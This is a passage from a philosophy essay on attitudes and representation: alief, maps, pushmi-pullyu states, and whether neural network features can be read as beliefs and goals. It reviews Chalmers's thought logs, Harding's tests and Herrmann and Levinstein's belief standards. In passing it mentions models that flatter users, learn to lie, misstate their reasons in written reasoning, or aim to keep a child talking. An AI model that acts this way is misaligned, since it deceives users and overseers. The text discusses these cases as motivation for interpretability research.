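This says that there is some x that is a sloop and that Mary wants. But she may want a sloop without wanting any particular one. To express this, "there is some x" has to go inside the description of what she wants:

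Mary wants that ∃x (x is a sloop and Mary has x).

A whole sentence now follows "that", so the desire has a propositional content.

Neil Sinhababu argues that "desires Johnny Depp" is shorthand for desiring that some state of affairs involving Depp obtain. Jenny, a fan, and Charles, a cannibal, both desire Depp, but to predict what they will do, one has to know that Jenny wants to talk with him and Charles wants to eat him. Sinhababu extends the idea to liking, fearing, loving and hating.

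*Limits of Propositionalism* concedes that desires may always be propositional but rejects extending this claim to attitudes such as liking. It argues that if liking Sally were just liking that some state of affairs involving her obtains, a colleague who likes that Sally is leaving the firm would like Sally. The propositionalist could choose a more specific state of affairs, but people who like Sally need not all like the same thing about her. Those who accept object-directed attitudes also lose no predictive power, since they accept propositional attitudes too.

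Fear is a more promising case for the propositionalist than love, because many philosophers think fear represents its object as dangerous. On their view, a boy's fear of the monster under his bed is accurate only if the monster is dangerous. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, accept this view only if representing danger helps explain something that a mere disposition to react to the thought of the monster would not. With love, it is hard even to name the property the beloved would need for the love to be accurate.

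The wording of our reports will not settle the dispute, because a report without a "that"-clause may still describe a propositional state. For example, Grzankowski and Montague describe Mark Sainsbury's view that "Galileo is thinking of the number seven" can be true because Galileo is thinking that seven is prime. In *Attitudes Towards Objects*, Grzankowski (2016) tries to say what object-directed attitudes are, not merely that they are not propositional.

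### Maps and shades of colour

A sketch map of a village, unlike Luthor's fear, can clearly be wrong. It is inaccurate if it places the pub north of the church and the pub is to the south. But it differs from a list of sentences because a mapmaker cannot place the pub without placing it in relation to everything else on the map. A map drawn to scale with five landmarks fixes the distance between every pair, ten distances in all, and moving the pub alters four of them. A writer can state how far the pub is from the church and leave the other nine distances open.

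Elisabeth Camp uses maps to investigate what makes a representation propositional. As Grzankowski and Montague explain, she sets aside the possible-worlds theory because pictures, graphs and maps all divide up the possibilities, so the theory would trivially count them all as propositional. She looks instead at how the parts of a representation combine, and concludes that in a propositional representation the combining operation takes a few separate elements, works on a wide range of them, treats them asymmetrically and can apply again to its own results.

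"The pub is old" has all of these features. It combines a few separate words, and almost any other subject could replace "the pub". "Old" describes the pub and not the reverse, and the sentence can go inside a longer one, such as "Jonah doubts that the pub is old". A symbol's position on a map, however, can vary continuously, and an ordinary map cannot embed another map to show what Jonah doubts. Camp argues against some theorists' view that a church symbol describes the place where it appears, as a predicate describes a subject. She and a possible-worlds theorist could agree about everything a map does and still disagree about whether to call its content a proposition.

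Gareth Evans made a related point about perception. A person looking at a paint chart can see more shades than she has concepts for. Under a yellow lamp she might misperceive one of them without being able to say exactly which shade she seemed to see. Philosophers call such content *nonconceptual*, meaning that a person can be in a state with that content without the concepts needed to specify it. John McDowell replied that she can form a concept on the spot by thinking "that shade". In Christopher Peacocke's theory of nonconceptual content, as Schroeter and colleagues describe it, visual experience assigns qualities such as redness to points in the space around the perceiver.

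An experience of this kind is accurate in some possible situations and inaccurate in others, so a possible-worlds theorist can still assign it a proposition. The person at the paint chart lacks concepts for what she sees, just as Fido lacks the concept of a bone, but both states may still have propositions.

### The hen's call and the glass walkway

When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come and eat. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) treats the call as both a description (there is food here now), like the detective's list in Anscombe's story, and a direction (come here and eat), like the shopper's list. The title refers to an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. Millikan assumes that a chick does not work out what to do from a belief about the food and a desire to eat. The call leads directly to action, so where the hen finds food determines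 where the chick goes.

A belief joined to a desire would be more complicated than this. To act, an animal needs both a goal and information, such as where food is. If it holds these separately, as desires and beliefs, it needs *practical inference*, the step from what it wants and how things are to what to do. The chick can do without that step, so Millikan thinks its state is more primitive than either belief or desire. The call does not obviously lack propositional content, since one can state what it describes and what it directs, but it involves no single attitude toward that content. Even a broad notion of attitude, such as the one Chalmers applies to machines, would have to allow for this.

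Millikan suspects that people have such states too. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" both describes how people eat and tells the child to eat that way. An intention may also direct a person's action while letting her make other plans based on the fact that she will perform it.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's idea fits badly with theories like hers that explain content by biological function. If such theories count simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, he argues, they must count all representations that way. The category would then no longer distinguish the hen's call from an ordinary belief. One could respond by revising the theory of content and keeping the category.

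Tamar Gendler has proposed a state that likewise connects how things appear with what to do. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk stand on glass some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) quotes a newspaper report of a woman there who clutched its side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. Visitors like her believe the walkway will hold, or they would not step onto it. Gendler argues that they are not deceiving themselves or anyone else, have not forgotten that the glass is solid, and are not hoping to be lucky.

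Gendler argues that the visitors also have an *alief*, an automatic cluster of associations that typically includes a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. On the Skywalk, the sight of a sheer drop arouses fear and prepares the visitor to retreat. She says that the content of an alief need not be propositional. Miyazono's *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* combines her idea with Millikan's.

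H. H. Price had earlier described people who avoid walking under ladders as having a "half-belief", which they drop when they are late for a train. Gendler replies that the states she describes are harder to drop. She imagines having to cross a glass bridge to rescue her child. She would cross, certain that the bridge was safe, but would still hesitate and shudder.

Eric Mandelbaum argues that alief faces a dilemma. If it has propositional content, such as that there is a dangerous drop ahead, it seems to be a belief that conflicts with the visitor's other beliefs. If it has no such content, it cannot explain what Gendler wants it to explain. An association between the idea of a drop and fear might make the visitor afraid, but it would not explain why she backs away from this particular piece of glass unless she also took it to be the edge of a drop.

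Gendler's defender could answer that the visitor already sees the drop in front of her, so her alief does not need a further judgement about where it is. This assumes that a person can see something as being in a place without believing it is there, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who does not believe it is bent. Alief would also be an odd kind of belief, because Gendler says that people in these cases would bet on their stated belief and reason from it. Mandelbaum's defender could reply that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs and use them on different occasions. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims.

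### Skill without content

Hubert Dreyfus thought that much skilled action involves no representation of a goal. In an example he took from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting and moves closer to a small one until she can see it well. She feels a tension when she is too near or too far, and she moves to relieve it without having a correct distance in mind. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a similar claim about the simplest forms of mind. They argue that responding reliably to something is not enough for content, because content can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. In their view, creatures acquire content only through shared practices such as language. Dennett also recognises know-how that is not written down anywhere inside a system, but he calls it "tacit representation".

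Schroeter and colleagues discuss certain bacteria whose movement can seemingly be explained without attributing content to them. Tiny magnetic structures inside each bacterium align with the earth's magnetic field, turning the bacterium so that it swims down to the oxygen-poor water it needs to survive. A mechanical account of the magnets and the bacterium's tail explains the whole movement, and the account is the same whether we say the structures represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety. Schroeter and colleagues therefore attribute content only where it helps to explain something.

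The gallery visitor is harder to explain in this way. She can walk round a bench that blocks her path, or lean back if she cannot move. Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way that does not depend on any particular behaviour. By that standard, something in the visitor may represent the view she is trying to get. Dreyfus's followers could reply that the tension alone can guide her, whichever way she moves. Evidence that she was aiming at the wrong distance, rather than just failing to reach a comfortable one, would favour the view that her state has content.

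### Negation, inference and separate desires

Anyone who can believe that the last bus has left can also believe that it has not. Object-directed attitudes cannot be negated in this way. Luthor can stop fearing Superman, or come to like him, but he cannot fear "not Superman". A map that marks every church can show that a village has none, but an ordinary map cannot show that the church is *not* by the river without placing it somewhere else. A hen that finds no food simply does not call. If Dreyfus is right about the gallery visitor, her skill has no content to negate.

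Gendler uses a 1990 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues to argue that aliefs are insensitive to negation. Subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, though the effect was weaker than in an earlier study in which the label read "sodium cyanide". They had seen the sugar poured and assigned the labels themselves, so they had little reason to take the label as a warning. The word "cyanide" seems to have triggered an association with poison despite the "not".

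A believer can also reason from one proposition to another. If the guest believes that the bus has left, and that she must walk if it has, she can conclude that she must walk. Luthor's suspicion that Superman is at the Fortress can serve as a premise, but his fear of Superman cannot, even though it helps explain what he does.

Maps allow something close to inference. If one map shows a mill south of a bridge and another shows a ford south of the mill, a traveller who combines them can see that the ford is south of the bridge. But ordinary maps have no equivalent of "if" or "either". Starzak and Newen describe accounts on which an animal that thought in maps or images could have beliefs but not make logical inferences.

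Aliefs are not sensitive even to simple equivalences. Gendler points out that "not poison" and "safe to consume" may evoke quite different associations in someone who knows they apply to the same substances. A person with a phobia about the number 13 may be untroubled by "7 + 6". Millikan's chicks do not need to infer anything in order to act.

These states rank differently on how well they separate belief from desire. A map ranks high, since a walker can use it to find the pub or to avoid it. Beliefs have the same flexibility. In an example that Starzak and Newen borrow, Harry believes that the sun is shining. He may go to the beach because he wants a tan or stay at home because he is worried about skin cancer. By contrast, the smell of oleic acid triggers certain ants to carry a dead nestmate out of the nest, so knowing that they have detected the smell is enough to predict what they will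 do with the body.

Learning can shape a pushmi-pullyu representation. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the intruder away. The plover can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it has identified something as a predator in this situation, it has only one response. Starzak and Newen therefore class its representation of predators as pushmi-pullyu. The Skywalk visitor's alief is similar because the fear and the impulse to retreat come with the sight of the drop, whatever she wants to do. Luthor's fear is less rigid, since it could lead him to hide from Superman or to build a weapon, depending on his other beliefs and desires.

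Starzak and Newen hold that this separation comes in degrees and that an animal can have it for some information but not for other information. Vervet monkeys have one escape response for eagles, another for snakes and another for leopards, but they use what they know about their social relations in many kinds of action. Fido could show such flexibility even if no English sentence fits his state. Suppose he digs by the fence when hungry, ignores the spot after a large meal, and leads a rival dog away from it. He would then be using the same information to serve different desires, which is evidence that his state is like a belief.

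## The case for reading features as beliefs and goals

Fido's information about the bone looks like a belief because he can use it for different purposes. A state inside a neural network might be flexible in the same way. Chalmers thinks researchers should look for such states, and he calls the project *propositional interpretability*. It aims to explain what an AI system does by identifying its attitudes toward propositions, much as we explain why a dinner guest walks home by saying she believes the last bus has left.

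Part of his case uses the "kill humans" example to argue that a list of active concepts does not identify a proposition, and that even a known proposition leaves open which attitude the system has toward it. Anyone who has to deal with a system needs to know whether it believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

Chalmers accepts that a network's arithmetic could in principle be used to predict everything it will do, and that this prediction could be more exact than one based on beliefs and goals. But people would struggle to follow it, it would not give the system's reasons, and it would miss generalisations. For example, thousands of different patterns of numbers might lead a chess program to move its queen to safety. The common factor may be that the program represents the queen as under attack.

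Chalmers does not claim that every feature is a belief or a goal. Some features in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet seem to correspond to single concepts, such as Rwanda, and one that responds to unsafe code may correspond to a proposition. He thinks the feature labelled "sycophancy" may be more like a character trait, since a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

### Thought logging

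Chalmers's long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the first entry is the system's goal of winning the game. The second is a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.8. The third is a new goal, to move the queen to f8, and the last records the move. If the second entry were only a supposition, the log would no longer explain why the system moved the queen.

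No log could include every attitude. Anyone who believes that the bus has left arguably also believes that either the bus has left or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless other beliefs of this kind. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. He would also like a log to include reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it.

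Those links could matter a great deal for prediction. Suppose a log has the same entry for two networks, "the bus left at ten or at eleven". One network read a smudged timetable that could have meant either time. The other read that the bus left at ten, which implies the entry. If both learn that no bus left at ten, the first should conclude that it left at eleven, while the second has lost its only reason for the entry. A log that didn't record reasons would describe the two networks identically until they diverged.

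Reading features as beliefs and goals resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis. In 1974 he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem the year before, but allowed only behaviour as evidence. Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his version on a real person. With a neural network, however, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, and rerun the same input with one number changed.

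Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give two reasons why this access is so useful. We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also thought that models offered too little behaviour to interpret, because they only produced text and did no long-term planning. This second reason is weaker for newer systems that act as agents. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, also argues for studying activations and weights instead of testing a model only from the outside.

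### Attitudes without minds

Many people would object that a network cannot believe anything because it lacks a mind, consciousness or understanding. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by introducing *generalised propositional attitudes*, which help to explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do but do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

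He also broadens what these attitudes can be directed at. He counts a mouse's internal map of its surroundings because it can be right or wrong about where things are, even though it is not structured like a sentence. The map's content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure. He considers including worship, which, like Lex Luthor's fear of Superman, is directed at an object, though he admits that this may stretch the term.

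Chalmers treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question, and he thinks it is partly verbal because several notions are close to what we call belief. He accepts Patricia and Paul Churchland's point that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from everyday psychology. Researchers may have to design better categories for machines, but he expects any useful replacements to include something like goals and models of the world.

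### Information and use

To write a thought log, a researcher needs a way to decide what each state represents. Chalmers finds that most theories rely on *information*, *use*, or both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, a neuron that fires when an edge with a certain slant is in view represents edges with that slant. Depending on the theory, the relevant conditions are those of the environment where the creature evolved or learned, or those of its present surroundings.

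According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying a feature makes a model talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the feature represents cats. The principle also applies to desires. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

Chalmers describes an experiment that relies almost entirely on how the model uses its internal states. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the part of the activations that came from the tower's name, restored the original values one layer at a time, and found a middle layer that was especially important for getting "Paris" back. When researchers retrain such a layer to produce "Rome", the model also advises people who want to see the tower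 to fly to Rome. We would expect this advice if retraining had changed a belief, but not if it had only swapped one word for another. However, later work found that the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would make that connection easily.

Neither information nor use seems enough on its own to determine what a representation means. Information works well for perception, but it is hard to say what a representation of addition or democracy would have to correlate with. Looking at how a representation is used works better for such abstract ideas, but often leaves more than one interpretation open. The case is stronger with both kinds of evidence, as when a probe reads the state of an Othello board from a network's activations, and editing the activations to change that reading also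 changes the network's moves.

### Harding's tests for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, provides exact tests for the conditions that Millière and Buckner apply to singular and plural subjects. She divides a network at one layer. The layers below it turn an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and the layers above turn *h(s)* into an output. She asks whether the activations at that layer represent some property Z of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

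Her first condition is that the activations carry information about Z. Let H(Z) be our uncertainty about Z before we see the activation, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

A probe can give a lower bound on this quantity, because its average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits. Then H(Z | h) is at most 0.3 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the part of speech.

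Information of this kind is very common. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but this does not mean that the tree represents its age. Harding's second condition is therefore that the network uses the information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher alters the activation so that a probe is less certain about Z and checks whether the output gets worse. For example, if the probe's probability for "noun" fell from 0.95 to 0.5, its uncertainty would rise from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

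One probe is not enough for this, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. Harding therefore requires that every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers becomes less certain. The change must also leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. She imagines testing BERT, a 2018 language model, on a sentence about a man with some children, where it has to choose between "waves" and "wave". If erasing the information about singular and plural also scrambled the model's analysis of which words go together, she could not tell which loss had caused a wrong verb. Harding acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate these requirements.

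Her third condition is that the activation could misrepresent Z. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activation so that the probes' outputs move towards "noun", without changing anything else. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the result supports the researcher's explanation. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no representation to correct.

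*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives a reason why representation should allow for error. A rock and a thermometer both carry information, and information in this sense is always true. Only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature, which is why it can get the temperature wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions close to Harding's but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Chalmers takes a position between them, since he thinks a good theory of content has to allow for error but that this requirement does little to determine what a particular state represents.

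Harding discusses representations in the parts of a system and does not claim that they are beliefs. A component that marks nouns could meet all three of her conditions without the model believing anything about nouns, so identifying beliefs requires further conditions.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark of truth that a model would attach to a sentence and use when generating text. They propose four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each could be measured with a probe that reads the activation at the end of a sentence and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The results given here for such a probe are invented.

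*Accuracy* means that the probe is usually right about things the model should know. For example, it might correctly classify 920 of 1,000 settled statements, half of them false. Herrmann and Levinstein use this standard because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The standard resembles the principle of charity that Rorty applied to Jonah's childhood. A model deliberately trained on falsehoods might have reasonable beliefs and still fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this limitation because it is much easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable.

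Other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier found that the accuracy of some apparently successful truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not".

*Coherence* means that the probe's readings are consistent with one another. Suppose it gives 0.90 to "Paris is in France" and 0.13 to "Paris is not in France". These should add up to 1, so they are off by only 0.03. Suppose it also gives 0.80 to "Proust was a French author". A coherent reading for the conjunction of this claim and "Paris is in France" must lie between 0.70 and 0.80, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than its less probable part, or less probable than 0.90 + 0.80 − 1. If the probe gives the conjunction 0.76 in one order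 and 0.35 in the other, it is responding to the wording as well as the meaning.

A researcher can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. The weakness of the standard is that many things besides belief are coherent. A feature that tracked what is true in a consistent detective story would also pass.

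*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading truth works across subjects. If our researcher trained the probe on sentences about cities, she can test it on 1,000 sentences about plants without retraining it. Classifying 880 correctly would suggest that the model represents truth similarly in both subjects, while 510 would be little better than guessing. She could also train a second probe on plants and compare the two probes' directions. If both directions have length 1, the projection of one on the other is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A result of 0.9 would count in favour of uniformity, and 0.1 against it.

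Herrmann and Levinstein say that this standard is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model could track truth piecemeal, marking it differently for cities and plants, and in some sense still have beliefs, but it would lack a single representation of truth that we could easily find. They cite weak evidence that current models track truth this way, but add that better methods might reveal a more complicated kind of uniformity. A low score may therefore reflect the limits of the probe as well as the organisation of the network.

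*Use* means that the model relies on the mark as a believer would rely on a belief. In one example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, it has changed its answer as we would expect if it had lost a belief about umbrellas. The researcher might write 100 such questions and find that the model answers 96 sensibly before the push and 41 afterwards. She should also try an equally large push in a random direction, because the drop might only show that damaging a network makes its answers worse. The random push should do much less harm, perhaps leaving 94 sensible answers.

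A representation can meet these standards to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Yet a feature that marked what most people accept, rather than what is true, could do well on all four if the researcher's list contained no popular mistakes. It would be accurate about Paris and fairly coherent, it could work across subjects, and the model could use it to give conventional answers. To tell the difference, the researcher would need cases where common opinion is wrong and the training text contained enough evidence for the model to learn the right answer.

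### Whether language models ought to be coherent

Incoherence counts against a system only if the system ought to be coherent. A toaster does not violate any norm of rationality, because none applies to it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such norms apply to language models.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are supposed to do. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, though not for every state that represents something. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it do that. They might represent the world accurately, but if a simpler, false representation predicted the text better, it would be the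 better one for that purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs. Since the text contains many contradictions, norms of coherence do not apply to them either.

Later training can make truth part of the purpose of a model's internal states, as when human raters reward the model for truthful answers. Norms of coherence then apply to those states. Selecting training text for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so the connection to truth may be less direct than their argument requires.

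Herrmann and Levinstein are more willing to attribute beliefs to a pure predictor. They think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from its training goal. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that a state may track the truth without being *supposed* to. But then they need to explain how truth became the standard for human beliefs if evolution selected for reproduction, and why the same explanation does not apply to a network that predicts better when it represents the world accurately.

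Norms about degrees of belief require some way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether *p* is the case and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, which they call as(*p*). They do the same for the ways of saying no, ds(*p*), and ignore evasive answers:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model is asked whether *p* is true, and it gives "yes" answers a probability of 0.72, "no" answers 0.18, and everything else 0.10. Its credence in *p* is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. When asked about *not-p*, it gives "yes" 0.36 and "no" 0.54, so its credence in *not-p* is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. The two credences add up to 1.2.

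An argument from the philosopher James Joyce shows why incoherent credences are a flaw in anything that aims at truth. Credences can be scored by squaring each one's distance from 1 if its proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding the squares, so that a lower total is better. Credences of 0.8 in *p* and 0.4 in not-*p* score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if *p* is true and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.18 and 0.98. The model would therefore have been closer to the truth with the coherent pair, whether *p* is true or false.

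This method measures what a model reveals in its answers. Hofweber and colleagues say that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie, a case where one would most want to examine internal features. Their results therefore support attributing beliefs to some models as wholes, but leave open whether any feature carries those beliefs. They also say that the results can be hard to interpret. When a model trained on contradictory text and later rewarded for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding at reproducing its training text.

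### Inconsistent people and unstable answers

Chalmers answers the objection that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs by noting that people give many wrong answers too. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that suggests a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording, he compares the model's state to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither clearly has a belief nor clearly lacks it. On Schwitzgebel's view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, even a machine without conscious experience could be a borderline believer if it had the right dispositions.

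Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that human beliefs, though inconsistent, are consistent enough to explain what people do. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it leaves open how much inconsistency is too much. The kind of inconsistency also matters. A woman who has promised to be in two places on Friday usually sees the problem when someone points it out and changes one of her plans. But if a probe's reading goes wrong whenever a sentence contains "not", the more likely explanation is that the probe was never measuring belief.

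### Telling a belief from a goal

A state's effects alone can fail to show whether it is a belief or a goal, even in a thermostat. The heating comes on when the temperature reading is below the setting. If the reading is 60 and the setting is 70, an engineer can turn the heating off by raising the reading to 75 or lowering the setting to 55. She could not tell from the boiler's behavior alone which of the two stood for the actual temperature. She could find out by opening a window, because cold air changes the reading but not the setting. This is Anscombe's contrast between the detective's list and the shopper's list, and drawing it requires evidence of what changes a state as well as what the state does.

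Language models make the problem harder because their goals are uncertain. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, though they would write very different things. If we edit a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, we know that "is" should become more likely than "are". We can't predict the effect of editing a belief so simply, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants.

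Chalmers observes that current methods identify beliefs better than goals. A researcher can train a probe for "the key is in the chest" because she knows when that is true, but she has no independent record of when the model wants the key to be there. Models that reason in written steps sometimes state their goals, but that reasoning often misstates why they answered as they did. The evidence for reading features as goals is therefore weaker than the evidence for reading them as beliefs, even though goals matter most to someone worried about what a system will do.

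### What generalised attitudes exclude

If even a thermostat has generalised attitudes, finding them in a large neural network is not very surprising. Some accounts of ordinary belief also apply to a wide range of systems. AI Wellbeing argues that the viable theories which explain belief through dispositions or interpretation imply that AI agents built on language models have beliefs and desires, and that many imply the same for simpler systems that produce no language.

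Chalmers can answer that the interesting question is which attitudes a system has. The claim that a network represents a particular user as a child and aims to keep her talking rules out many other possibilities. He also says that it will take work to define the conditions for such attitudes and show what they explain. Attitudes explain almost nothing about a thermostat that its wiring diagram does not, and the magnetic bacteria that Schroeter and colleagues discuss are a similar case. But attitudes might be the only explanation of a network with billions of weights that a person could follow.

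That answer is less helpful with states like the retired officer's eye for defensible ground. Unlike a map, which can be wrong, the officer's habit of noticing ridges need not represent anything as being so. If Chalmers requires content that can be true or false, his view excludes the officer's habit and may exclude some features for the same reason. If he also admits object-directed states such as worship, it is hard to see what mental state would be an exception, and calling a state "propositional" is no longer very informative.

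### Content outside the network

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. His example persuaded many philosophers that someone there who says "water" is thinking about XYZ, even if everything inside her head is the same as in ours. If so, researchers could know every number in a network and still not know what a feature represents. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the evidence, or settling for content that depends only on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option would often be enough to predict what the system will do.

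He is less sure whether a language model's attitudes are about the world or only about words, a question he calls tricky. He thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. He also accepts that their psychology may be quite unlike ours, but expects that a system that desires something will still tend to do what it believes will get it. He thinks this is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

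*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges thought logging. It argues that if attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible logs might do this equally well, so the interpreter would have to choose between them. It concludes that researchers must either give up this view of attitudes or justify constraints strict enough to single out one log. Chalmers may have a reply, because he appeals to the information a state carries as well as to interpretation. Replying is harder for philosophers who think that an agent's beliefs just are the pattern an interpreter finds in its behaviour.

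## The case that beliefs belong to whole systems and not to their parts

The designer of a chess program once told Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since anyone who knew this could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. But as far as Dennett could tell, nothing inside the program had content like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and asks what could make the designer's remark true.

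Dennett's answer relies on the *intentional stance*, which means treating a machine as an agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. One can also predict what a machine will do from its physics or its design, but someone playing chess against a computer has to take the intentional stance because she cannot trace the currents in its circuits between moves. On Dennett's view, if this strategy works reliably and in a wide enough range of situations, the system as a whole has the beliefs, whether or not any part of it contains a matching sentence.

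### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Dennett distinguishes *explicit* from *tacit* representation. A system represents a fact explicitly when some working part of it stands for that fact, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price. The representation is tacit when the knowledge shows only in what the system is disposed to do. For example, a pocket calculator gives 12 for both 5 + 7 and 7 + 5, but it need not contain any statement that the order of addition makes no difference.

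A regress argument shows that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess program stores the rule for moving a knight. To use the rule, it must find it, recognise that a piece is a knight and work out which squares the rule allows. If each of these steps required consulting another stored rule, the program would have to find and apply that rule in the same way, and it would never move. At some point it must act correctly without consulting a stored rule. However, the argument does not establish which knowledge is tacit. A program could store its beliefs about queens explicitly and still rely on tacit know-how to read them.

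Cummins describes several ways a chess program could bring its queen out early without representing that as a goal. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scored well enough. If its scoring rewarded aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, the other pieces' moves would score poorly and it would turn to the queen too soon. Or its plan for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents could force the queen out to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, bringing the queen out early is the opponent's goal.

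Cummins also considers a program that contains the instruction to bring the queen out early and executes it. He denies that even this program believes it should do so, because a system can execute a rule without representing it, as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. He holds that a belief requires a representation that the system can reason from and assess against evidence. The instruction about the queen does not meet this standard, though the program's record of where the pieces stand comes close.

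The difference can affect performance. Cummins compares an expert who checks the plug as soon as an appliance fails to start with a novice who remembers that unplugged appliances do not start and infers that she should check. The novice will be slower and make different mistakes. Similarly, a player who believed in early queen moves might advise others to make them and change her mind after losing fifty games, but a program with a badly designed scoring rule would do neither. Dennett can accept this, since advising and changing one's mind are dispositions too. The designer's remark would then be a rough attribution that predicts the program's opening moves well but little else.

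### Matching a profile

Schwitzgebel (2012) argues in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that having an attitude is mainly having the dispositions that ordinary people would expect of someone with that attitude. A woman who thinks her colleagues are talented will say so if asked, seek their advice, feel some pride in working with them, and hesitate before deciding that one of them has said something foolish. He counts feelings and private thoughts as well as outward behaviour, and he allows for lapses when she is asleep or in a foul mood.

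To show that these dispositions matter more than the structures underlying them, Schwitzgebel imagines a future brain scanner finding a sentence in Andi's head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". Andi would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel expects most people to deny that she believes the sentence. He also imagines aliens who eagerly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan for it and take pleasure in it. He thinks we should say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even if they turn out to be made entirely of balsa wood.

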